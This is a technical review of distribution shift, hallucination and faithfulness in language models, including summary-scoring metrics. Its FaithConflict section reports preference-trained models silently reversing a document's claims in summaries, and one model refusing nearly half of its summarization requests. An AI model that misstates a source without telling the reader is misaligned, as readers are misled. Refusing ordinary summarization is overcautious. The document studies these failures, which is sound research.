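Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the correct translation and to those of a distractor, a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar inputs, the conventionally trained model gave the correct translation clearly higher probability for only the first few tokens. After that, the tokens of both were about equally probable, so a model that starts on a wrong sentence can finish it with almost no loss of probability. On medical inputs the later tokens showed a similar pattern, but the correct translation had a much larger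 advantage at the start, so the model rarely started on a wrong sentence. Minimum risk training widened the gap between correct translations and distractors at later positions.

This also explains the otherwise odd finding that a wider beam search produced more hallucinations. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial translations at every step, so a larger k lets it look further for a probable translation. Raising k from 1 to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 27% to 39% with the label-smoothed model, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training. With 50 candidates, a hallucination whose first words are improbable can stay in the search and rank above the other candidates later.

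### How much exposure bias explains

Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is "partially to blame" for hallucinations. The experiment doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, since roughly four fifths of the hallucinations remained. Some of those that disappeared also didn't become good translations. A translation only counts as a hallucination if it is at least partially fluent, so it can stop counting as one by becoming less fluent, without becoming any more accurate. Minimum risk training turned the sentence about driving into "Do not apply to dleugner", which the annotators rated inadequate and not fluent. Wang and Sennrich prefer this output because it is at least an attempt to translate the German word for "denier", and because a reader would notice the problem.

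Minimum risk training also changes two things at once. It trains the model on its own prefixes, and it optimizes the BLEU score of the whole sentence rather than the probability of each token. Either change could explain the benefit. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a translation model to a new dataset by rewarding translations it generated. When every translation got the same reward, BLEU rose by at most about 0.1 from 20.35. When the reward depended on quality, minimum risk training raised it to 27.08. Training the model on its own outputs thus helped little without feedback on which ones were good. This doesn't refute the exposure bias account, because a model can hardly learn to recover from a bad prefix if training rewards every continuation equally. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also didn't count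 hallucinations, and their model got feedback on the new kind of text, which Wang and Sennrich's model never did.

Müller and colleagues got a similar reduction, from 35% to 29%, with a method called reconstruction, which trains the model to produce translations from which it can recover the source sentence. Both methods probably work by making the output depend more on the source, whatever caused the model to underuse it.

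### When the document contradicts what the model has learned

The rates from these experiments don't apply to today's large language models. The translation systems were small and had learned from a single kind of text, whereas a model pretrained on the web has probably processed a lot of law, scripture and film dialogue. But part of the underlying mechanism remains, because current models still generate text from their own earlier tokens and are still pretrained to predict the next token of existing text. Later training, however, often includes reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, which resembles the remedy Wang and Sennrich tested.

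Large models can depart from a source for a different reason. They have absorbed so much information about the world that the source may contradict some of it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset called FaithConflict to measure how often this happens. It contains 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differ only in one central claim, which both present as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. For example, the study concludes that the Earth orbits the Sun in the confirming version, and that the Sun orbits the Earth in the opposing version. The model has to summarize the document in one sentence, and a faithful summary of the opposing version has to report that the study found that the Sun orbits the Earth.

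A model judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, labels each summary as faithful or as one of several kinds of failure. It accepts a summary that reports the claim and separately notes that the claim is wrong. The main measure is the FaithGap:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful share (confirming)} - \text{faithful share (opposing)}$$

Llama-3.1 70B, for example, was faithful to 95.7% of the confirming documents and 69.6% of the opposing ones, a FaithGap of 26.1 percentage points. The paired documents have the same style and length, so those can't explain the gap. The opposing documents are unusual in their content, since hardly any real study concludes that the Sun orbits the Earth.

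The effect of stored knowledge is easiest to see in claims about plain facts and mathematics, where a false claim does no harm. The gap for these claims averaged 16.8 points across 22 models and training checkpoints. It was close to zero for contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a proper scientific hypothesis, as expected if the gap arises only where training has given the model a firm answer. The gap also grew with model size in the Llama-3.1 family, from 12.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to 29.9 for the 70-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with larger models storing firmer answers, though they differ in other ways too.

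The gaps were largest, averaging 30.7 points, for claims that Zahraei and colleagues call safety-related: dangerous health advice, pseudoscience and prejudice about social groups. They attribute much of this gap to alignment training, the later stages of training that make a model helpful and harmless. They argue that this training leads models to change what a document says without telling the reader.

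Some models reverse a document's claim without telling the reader much more often than others. On opposing safety documents, Tulu-3 70B, after preference training, reported the opposite of the claim in 46.9% of cases without indicating the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 1.3% of cases but refused to summarize the document in 46.6%. Refusals count as unfaithful here, but no reader would mistake one for a summary. The judge's instructions also treat "according to the document" as an unfaithful weakening of the claim, although many editors would consider it good practice.

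Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, but nearly always by hedging or making other visible changes. Only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim, so the silent reversals in FaithConflict seem to depend heavily on its official-sounding documents. The Reddit posts have no confirming versions, so it is unclear how much the models would have hedged if the posts had been true.

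Models may do even worse on long documents, since *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* found a sudden drop in accuracy on long tasks. The FaithConflict documents average only 264 words, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model loses track of a long source.

### Comparing checkpoints

To find out when the gap appears, Zahraei and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after successive stages of training. The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 publish checkpoints from three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

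| FaithGap, percentage points | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In all four models, the gap at least doubled during DPO. Each DPO model starts from the SFT model in the column before, so this is good evidence that something in DPO widens the gap. The gap for plain facts and mathematics also grew, from 5.7 to 21.0 points in Tulu-3 70B, so the effect isn't limited to sensitive topics.

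A second analysis asks whether training changes how strongly a model favours faithful summaries over unfaithful ones. Zahraei and colleagues sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final OLMo-3 7B model and kept the documents that had at least one faithful and one unfaithful summary. They then had the earlier checkpoints score these same summaries. The score of a summary y of a document x at checkpoint t is

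$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log P_t(y \mid x) - \log P_t(y)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The first term is the log-probability of the summary given the document, and the second is its log-probability without the document. The difference measures how much the document raises the probability of the summary. Perplexity, by contrast, uses only the first term.

For each document, the researchers computed how often a faithful summary scored higher than an unfaithful one. This is the same calculation as AUROC, so 0.5 is chance level. The result stayed above 0.5 at every training stage. For safety documents, it fell sharply at DPO and recovered only partly. For the other documents, DPO had little effect, and the result was higher for the final model than for the base model.

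But the subtraction can hide cases where the model's prior tendencies override the document. Suppose a faithful summary ("the Sun orbits the Earth") has an average log-probability per token of −1.0 with the document and −3.0 without it, while an unfaithful summary of equal length ("the Earth orbits the Sun") has −0.8 and −1.5. The faithful summary gets the higher score, 2.0 against 0.7, but the unfaithful one is more probable given the document, which is the probability the model uses to generate text. The score subtracts the model's prior tendency to write that the Earth orbits the Sun, even though that tendency is what overrides the document. This may be why the score shows no decline for facts and mathematics in OLMo-3 7B, although the model's FaithGap for them rose from 9.7 points after SFT to 15.3 in the final version.

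### What would count against the causal claim

If safety training causes the gap, removing the safety data should shrink it. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1 8B with the Tulu-3 procedure, both on the full data and on data from which a classifier had removed the safety-related examples.

| FaithGap, percentage points | All documents | Safety | Facts and maths | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
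| SFT, full data | 9.7 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 8.7 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 |
| DPO, full data | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 |

Without the safety data, the overall gap after DPO fell by only 1.6 points, which is little more than the margin of error on a single faithfulness rate. On safety documents it fell by 7.5 points to 32.9, but DPO still more than doubled the gap on these documents. Zahraei and colleagues call safety supervision a primary driver of unfaithfulness in this area, which seems too strong given these numbers. The classifier may have missed some safety examples, but it would have to have missed many to account for most of the gap. More likely, preference training in general widens the gap and safety data adds to it.

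They propose that the preference pairs penalize faithful summaries of objectionable documents. To check this, they scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers with the Tulu-3 reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of the safety pairs and 97.4% of the contested ones. If the preference data trained models to override documents of every kind, the safety figure should be below 50%. The figure for plain facts was below 50%, at 23.1%, so the explanation has some support there. However, the researchers had written these answers from templates. With real model outputs, the scores for safety documents slightly favored unfaithful answers, perhaps because many of those were well-written corrections.

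The researchers also reran the DPO stage of Tulu-3 8B on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was always a faithful summary of an opposing document. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that preference data can reduce the problem, but not that the original preference data caused it. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preference data, which would require training several algorithms on identical data. If another algorithm learned the same preferences equally well but left the gap small, DPO itself would be the more likely cause. Running DPO on preferences unrelated to truth or harm, such as a preference for shorter answers, would also help. If the gap still doubled, neither safety training nor a penalty on faithful summaries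 could be the main explanation.

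## Benchmarks that shift the input

A test of how models handle unfamiliar inputs should ideally change only how familiar the inputs are, but this is hard to do with text. When Müller and colleagues moved their translation systems from medical text to the Koran, they changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure and possibly the difficulty at once. Benchmarks differ mainly in which of these they keep constant.

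### Five ways to build a shifted test

| Method | Example | What stays the same | What may change besides familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired datasets | Train on product reviews, test on tweets | The task and the set of labels | Text length, annotators, difficulty |
| Later dates | Train on a chatbot's prompts up to June, test on July's | The service that collects the prompts | Who uses it and what for |
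| New users or regions | Train on prompts from Tokyo, test on prompts from Paris | The service | Language, and how much people repeat themselves |
| Rare formats | Ask for a program in an obscure language instead of Python | The problem to solve | How hard the solution is to write down |
| Perturbed inputs | Change the numbers in a maths problem | Nearly all of the text | The difficulty, if the edit changes how to solve the problem |

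Perturbed inputs give the closest control, because the evaluator can compare each item with its original. The paired documents of FaithConflict work this way. However, the edits may be unlike anything real users write. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) chose paired datasets for this reason in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, arguing that shifts without artificial edits better represent the problems models meet in use. But two datasets collected by different people for different purposes differ in many ways besides familiarity.

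### GLUE-X and BOSS

Two older benchmarks show how the paired-dataset method works. GLUE is a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds 13 test datasets from other sources. For example, a model might learn to tell positive from negative sentiment in film reviews and then be tested on Amazon product reviews.

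All 19 models in the main comparison scored lower on the new data, with an average drop of 20% relative to their original scores. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Yang and colleagues also gave people instructions and a few examples from the original datasets, then had them label 1,000 items from each new dataset. The human average had a smaller drop, from 87.1 to 81.3.

The human baseline is a useful control for difficulty, though a rough one, since some of the human scores were still provisional. A single task, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, also accounts for 2.6 of the 6.7 points between people and ELECTRA-large on the new data.

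Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that tests on shifted inputs were often too easy. For example, a sentiment model trained on Amazon reviews still scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted test sets. They looked for test sets that came from different sources, had little similarity in meaning to the training data, and were hard for a model trained on that data.

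| Task | Score on familiar data | Scores on the three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 90.9 | 47.4, 49.9, 75.2 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 87.2 | 57.5, 63.8, 68.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 | 36.2, 37.1, 63.3 |
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 79.9 | 69.1, 48.0, 45.5 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 93.1 | 51.2, 63.8, 37.5 |

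Yuan and colleagues picked the datasets partly for the size of the drop, so these results don't show how much performance usually drops under distribution shift. For sentiment, the Amazon-trained model averaged 75.0% on all six candidate datasets and 57.5% on the three they chose. Two of the rejected candidates have no neutral class, which makes them easier. Choosing hard cases is reasonable if the aim is a benchmark that models won't quickly master, but it makes the average score hard to interpret.

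The selection also affects comparisons between models. Yuan and colleagues found that small fine-tuned models did best on familiar data, while large language models did better on most of the shifted sets. On the hardest sentiment set, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5% without any examples, against 47.4% for the fine-tuned model. But Yuan and colleagues included that set partly because the fine-tuned model scored poorly on it. Large models are probably still more robust, but a comparison on datasets chosen because fine-tuned models do badly on them will exaggerate the difference. Yuan and colleagues also can't be sure which of the datasets were absent from the large models' pretraining data.

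For this report, the main limitation of GLUE-X and BOSS is that neither includes tasks in which the model writes freely, such as summarization or translation. In GLUE-X, models choose a label or rate how similar two sentences are. BOSS adds two tasks in which the answer is a piece of the input, either the names in a text or a passage that answers a question. A program can compare all of these outputs with the correct answer. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still fail when it writes freely, for example by translating a passage from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines".

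### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

If models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, an evaluator could rank them without building a shifted test. Awadalla and colleagues looked for this pattern in over 350 question-answering models. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the familiar data and 15 other datasets as the unfamiliar data, including questions about news articles, Amazon reviews and medical papers. They scored the models by F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

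Among models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other datasets well. The relationship is close to a straight line when both scores p are converted to logits, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 93% is about as large as one from 50% to 60%.

The line provides a way to separate robustness from general quality. If β is the trend fitted to the fine-tuned models, the effective robustness of a model f is

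$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = s_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(s_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

where $s_{\text{ID}}$ and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ are its scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. Suppose the trend predicts 60 on unfamiliar data for a model with 85 on SQuAD. If the model gets 66, its effective robustness is 6 points. A model that improves on both kinds of data along the line is better, but its effective robustness is still zero.

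Most of the things researchers varied had little effect on this measure. Fine-tuned models of different architectures and sizes were on the same line, as were models trained with two methods designed to improve robustness. Models that had learned less from SQuAD were clearly above the line. Some of these got only the question and passage, and others also got a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning), but neither group was trained further. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than ten points on SQuAD, but they did about equally well on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, effective robustness fell. SQuAD scores are therefore a decent guide for comparing models adapted in the same way, but a poor one for choosing between fine-tuning and prompting.

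The pattern also fails for some pairs of datasets. In GLUE-X, the relationship was roughly linear for most tasks but reversed for MRPC, in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. T5-small, with 61 million parameters, scored higher on the shifted paraphrase data than ELECTRA-large, with 334 million. Yang and colleagues suspect that small test sets caused the reversal. The small set would have to be the original one, since the shifted sets for this task contain over 400,000 pairs.

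Yuan and colleagues found three other exceptions when they varied model size, training time, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters. In question answering, scores on the shifted data rose slowly at first and then much faster. In one test of whether a sentence follows from another, scores fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learned a shortcut, such as looking for words that both sentences share, and learned the real task later. But these scores stayed between roughly 28% and 38%, and guessing among three labels gives 33%, so even the best of these models had learned almost nothing that carried over to the shifted data. The clearest failure was in toxicity detection, where models that did better on familiar comments consistently did worse on comments that a program had altered to fool them.

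The linear pattern may not extend to free text. The translation experiments of Müller and colleagues and of Wang and Sennrich give some reason for doubt, since the systems' scores on medical text did not predict how often they would hallucinate on unfamiliar text.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned LLaMA models to summarize Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles from CNN/DailyMail. They trained some models only to imitate example summaries. They trained others further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that a second model, trained on human comparisons, predicts people would prefer. GPT-4 then chose between each generated summary and the human reference.

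The RLHF models did better than the imitation-only models on both the posts and the articles. Across their experiments, which also covered instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF's advantage tended to grow as the shift got larger. RLHF also made the outputs much less varied.

Comparing the two kinds of model is more informative than comparing results on the two kinds of text. Generated summaries are judged against a summary by the post's author on Reddit, and against a journalist's highlights on CNN/DailyMail. If a model wins less often on news, its summaries may be worse, or the journalist's highlights may be better than the Reddit summaries. The comparison between models is fair because both are judged against the same highlights for the same articles.

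This result may not conflict with the finding of Zahraei and colleagues that preference training made summaries less faithful when a document contradicted what the model had learned. Giving news articles to a Reddit summarizer mainly changes the form of the input, whereas the documents in FaithConflict look ordinary but make extraordinary claims. Preference training could plausibly help with an unfamiliar form and hurt with extraordinary claims. A judge that picks the better summary overall may also miss a small unfaithful change.

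### LENS

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took their shifts from real use. Their framework, LENS, draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered people free access in exchange for permission to keep the data. Seegmiller and Preum used about 479,000 English opening prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, with the replies, and divided them in three ways:

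- **By time.** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months.
- **By user group.** They grouped users, identified by IP address, by when they first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent. This gave eight usable groups, such as early users with few prompts.
- **By region.** They compared nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Pairing different parts for training and testing produced 192 settings. In each setting, the experiment goes as follows:

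1. A base model learns to imitate the OpenAI replies to prompts from one part of the data, such as Tokyo. I will call the result the source-trained model.
2. A second copy of the same base model learns from another part, such as California. This is the target-trained model, which Seegmiller and Preum call the oracle.
3. Both models answer the same 100 new prompts from California.
4. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, picks the better answer to each prompt or declares a tie.

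With three base models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3 8B) and 27 source datasets, this took 81 source-trained models and 57,600 comparisons.

Seegmiller and Preum mainly use MAUVE to measure how far apart two sets of prompts are. It turns each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. A value near 1 means the sets are almost indistinguishable, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection score 0.96.

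| Shift | Settings | MAUVE | Source-trained model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as a performance drop with a 73% average loss. The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the source-trained model lost to a model trained on the target data, not a fall in accuracy. The loss rate for time shifts was 44%, which is close to parity, because two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42%. The loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were, so a model whose answers were always slightly worse could lose every comparison and still be usable.

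### Why user groups look so much worse than time

Oddly, the source-trained model almost never wins on shifts between user groups, even though these shifts are slightly smaller than the time shifts when measured by MAUVE. California and Tokyo, for example, have a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time shifts, but the loss rate between them is 77%.

The design probably explains part of this. When the target is a user group or a region, the target-trained model is trained only on the target, but when the target is a month, it is trained on that month and every earlier one. If the target is the eighth month, only about an eighth of the target-trained model's data comes from that month, and the source-trained model may have been trained on most of the other seven. The two models are therefore much more alike in a time setting, whatever the size of the shift, so the loss rates for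 the three kinds of shift aren't directly comparable.

Repeated prompts could also favour the target-trained model. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of prompts and found that heavy users often filled in templates. One template, which asked for a very short reply to send in a discussion, appeared several times with different messages. They removed exact duplicates, but that leaves such near-copies in place. They also kept the training and test prompts separate, but describe no step to prevent one user's prompts from appearing in both. A target-trained model may therefore have been trained to imitate OpenAI's answers to dozens of prompts almost identical to those in its test, in which case it would need little general skill to win.

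The regional examples hint at the same problem. Two of the prompts from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed story", and two from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports. A few busy people may account for much of a region's data. (One of the Paris prompts is in French, despite the restriction to English, so some of the regional shift may simply be a change of language.)

But templates from heavy users can't explain everything. Two of the eight groups consist of people who sent few prompts, and Seegmiller and Preum found their prompts much more varied. These groups are the target in 14 of the 56 settings. The standard deviation of the loss rate across all 56 settings is only about four percentage points, so the average loss rate in those 14 can't be much below 80%. Either the light users also repeat themselves more than the sample suggests, or something else favours the target-trained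 model.

Two controls would help settle this. Splitting the data by user, so nobody's prompts appear in both training and test, would remove most of the near-copies. Training two models on different random samples from the same group would show whether the method rates them equally when there is no shift. Seegmiller and Preum report such a baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Until someone runs these controls, LENS is good evidence that prompts differ between people, places and periods, but weak evidence of how much the difference harms a model's answers. The verdicts also depend on GPT-4o, and model judges have weaknesses.

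### Unfamiliar output that a computer can check

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) needs no judge because the answers are programs that can be run and checked. It has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and requires solutions in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Among them are Brainfuck, which has eight commands; Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks; and Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play. An interpreter runs each program on six test inputs, and the program passes only if all six outputs match the expected ones exactly.

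Only the programming language of the answer changes between versions of each problem. In Python and JavaScript, the best of the five models tested solved every problem. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 11.2%, or nine of the 80 problems. GPT-5.4 achieved this in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in two dimensions, when allowed up to five attempts with feedback from the interpreter. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, and all the problems solved in the other esoteric languages were from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

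Sharma and Chopra interpret the collapse as a result of leaving the training distribution. Python has about 685,000 repositories under its topic tag on GitHub, while Brainfuck has about 2,000 and Shakespeare has 11. But esoteric languages are also designed to be hard. The same problems can in principle be solved in all of them, but not equally easily, and a skilled Python programmer would struggle with Brainfuck too. The repository counts also don't match the results very well, since Befunge-98 has the best score of the esoteric languages but only 86 repositories, fewer than Whitespace with 125. Scores from people who had just read the same documentation would help to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, as the human baseline does in GLUE-X.

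In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the interpreter rejected 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts as invalid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 35% to 60% of first attempts ran but gave the wrong output. These errors are harder to notice, like those in a fluent but unfaithful summary, though six test inputs are enough to expose them.

### Estimating performance without new labels

All of these benchmarks need correct answers or a judge for the shifted data. But evaluators often have only the raw inputs for the new setting, plus checked outputs for familiar inputs. A standard solution is to give more weight to the familiar examples that resemble the new ones.

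Suppose a hospital checks a model's summaries of its letters and finds errors in 10% of the summaries of short letters and 40% of those of long ones. If 80% of the letters are short, the overall error rate is 16%. At a second hospital, half the letters are short and half are long. To estimate the error rate there, the evaluator weights each of the first hospital's short letters by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each of its long ones by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives 25%.

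This works only if length is the only relevant difference. If the second hospital's doctors also use more abbreviations, the estimate may be too low. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same thing happens when the evaluator uses a language model to compare the texts. The model's internal representation of a text loses some of the information in it, and factors such as who wrote the text may not be in it at all. They derive a limit on the resulting error:

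$$\text{worst-case loss} = \hat{L} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the weighted estimate, and the evaluator can compute σ and ν from the data. The term σ measures how far the actual errors are from those predicted by the observed features, and ν is the root mean square of the weights, which grows as the two sets of texts become less alike. The other three terms describe the missing factors. $C_Y$ measures how much they would improve the prediction of errors, $C_D$ measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two effects coincide.

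In the hospital example, σ is about 0.35 and ν is 1.25. If the product $\rho\, C_Y\, C_D$ is 0.2, the worst-case error rate is about 34% instead of 25%. However, this product can't be estimated from the data. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features, measuring how much their absence matters, and using the result as a guide to the features that are actually missing.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4.1 using MATH, a set of competition problems, and MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of them. The simple alterations change surface details such as the numbers, and the hard ones change the reasoning a solution requires. The ordinary weighted estimate was too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, and more so for the hard ones. The researchers could make the worst-case formula match the true score by assuming strong enough missing factors, but they chose that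 strength using the known score, so the match isn't a successful prediction. It does show that the missing factors mattered more for the hard alterations, as one would expect.

The right assumption also varies a lot between datasets. When Lin and colleagues trained models to minimize the worst-case loss, the best value of the product was about 0.8 for one dataset and 0.06 for another. When the value was too large, the trained model eventually got worse.

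The method also assumes overlap, meaning that any text that can occur in the new setting could also have occurred in the familiar one. This is roughly true for letters from two hospitals, but not when a summarizer trained on BBC articles is given transcripts of casual chats. No weighting of news articles can make them represent chats, so evaluators have to score summaries of the chats themselves.

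## Automatic scoring of summaries

A person can take several minutes to compare a summary with its source, so most evaluations use a program to score summaries. The scoring methods fall into five families, which differ mainly in what they compare the summary with.

| Family | Input besides the summary | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (ROUGE, BERTScore) | A reference summary | A similarity, usually between 0 and 1 |
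| Entailment (SummaC) | The source | The average support for each sentence |
| Question answering (QAGS) | The source | How far two sets of answers agree |
| Claim checking (FActScore, MiniCheck) | The source or other documents | A verdict on each claim, or the share of supported claims |
| Model judge (G-Eval) | The source and a written rubric | A rating, often from 1 to 5 |

A small example shows how they work. The source is a hospital letter:

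> Mrs Hill, 71, spent three days in hospital with pneumonia. She went home on Thursday with antibiotics. She is allergic to penicillin.

A doctor's reference summary reads, "The patient spent three days in hospital with pneumonia. She went home with antibiotics." One system writes a faithful paraphrase: "A lung infection kept Mrs Hill on a ward for three days. She left on medication." Another repeats the reference almost word for word but gets the length of stay wrong: "The patient spent nine days in hospital with pneumonia. She went home with antibiotics."

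### Overlap with a reference

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Let $c_y(w)$ and $c_r(w)$ be the number of times a word $w$ occurs in the summary $y$ and the reference $r$. ROUGE-1 counts the matches $m$ and combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

$$m = \sum_w \min\big(c_y(w), c_r(w)\big), \qquad P = \frac{m}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|r|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

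Here $|y|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words. The minimum prevents a summary from scoring higher by repeating a word.

The reference has 14 words. The paraphrase has 16 and shares only "three", "days" and "she" with it.

| Summary | Matches | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 3 | 3/16 | 3/14 | 0.20 |
| Near copy, wrong number | 13 | 13/14 | 13/14 | 0.93 |

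The summary with the wrong length of stay scores more than four times as high as the faithful one.

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. It replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" have a ROUGE-1 of 1.0 but a ROUGE-L of 0.6, because their longest common subsequence, "the called the", has three of the five words. ROUGE-L doesn't help with the hospital letter, because the matching words are already in the same order and both scores stay the same.

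Embedding-based scores try to give credit for synonyms. BERTScore, the best known, uses a language model to turn each word or word piece into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. For every vector $\mathbf{y}_i$ in the summary, it finds the most similar vector $\mathbf{r}_j$ in the reference and averages the similarities:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(\mathbf{y}_i, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

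Recall is computed the same way, starting from the words in the reference, and the final score combines the two as in ROUGE. "Lung infection" can now get credit for resembling "pneumonia". Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in a short review of scoring methods in *Faithfulness metric fusion* that BERTScore outperformed word overlap in many studies. But "nine" and "three" also occur in very similar contexts and are likely to have similar vectors, so a wrong number may lower the score even less than it does in ROUGE.

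Both methods also depend on the reference being right. The journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article included "2016", which the article did not. A system that adds the same year gets credit for the match, while one that sticks to the article scores lower on recall.

### Entailment against the source

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Early attempts to check summaries this way failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a mismatch in length, because the models had been trained on pairs of sentences but researchers gave them whole documents. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a three-sentence summary, although no sentence in the document supported the summary's third sentence.

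Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Split the source into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$.
2. Have the entailment model score every pair, which gives a probability $E_{ij}$ that source sentence $i$ supports summary sentence $j$.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the score of the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

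Suppose an entailment model gives these probabilities for the hospital letter (the numbers are invented, but a good model should give something similar):

| Source sentence | Paraphrase, sentence 1 | Paraphrase, sentence 2 | Near copy, sentence 1 | Near copy, sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days with pneumonia | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Home with antibiotics | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
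| Allergic to penicillin | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The paraphrase scores 0.92 and the near copy 0.51, so the order is now right.

However, averaging can hide an error in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. A faithful ten-sentence summary in looser wording that scores 0.88 on every sentence would rank below it. Checking the lowest sentence score as well as the average makes single errors easier to catch.

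Using only the best source sentence can also give a low score to a faithful summary sentence that combines facts from several. "Mrs Hill had pneumonia and went home on Thursday" is faithful, but no single sentence of the letter supports all of it. Scoring two source sentences at a time partly fixes this. A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for a summary sentence, sorting them into 50 bins and learning a weight for each bin. On six collections of human-labelled news summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version (guessing gets 50%).

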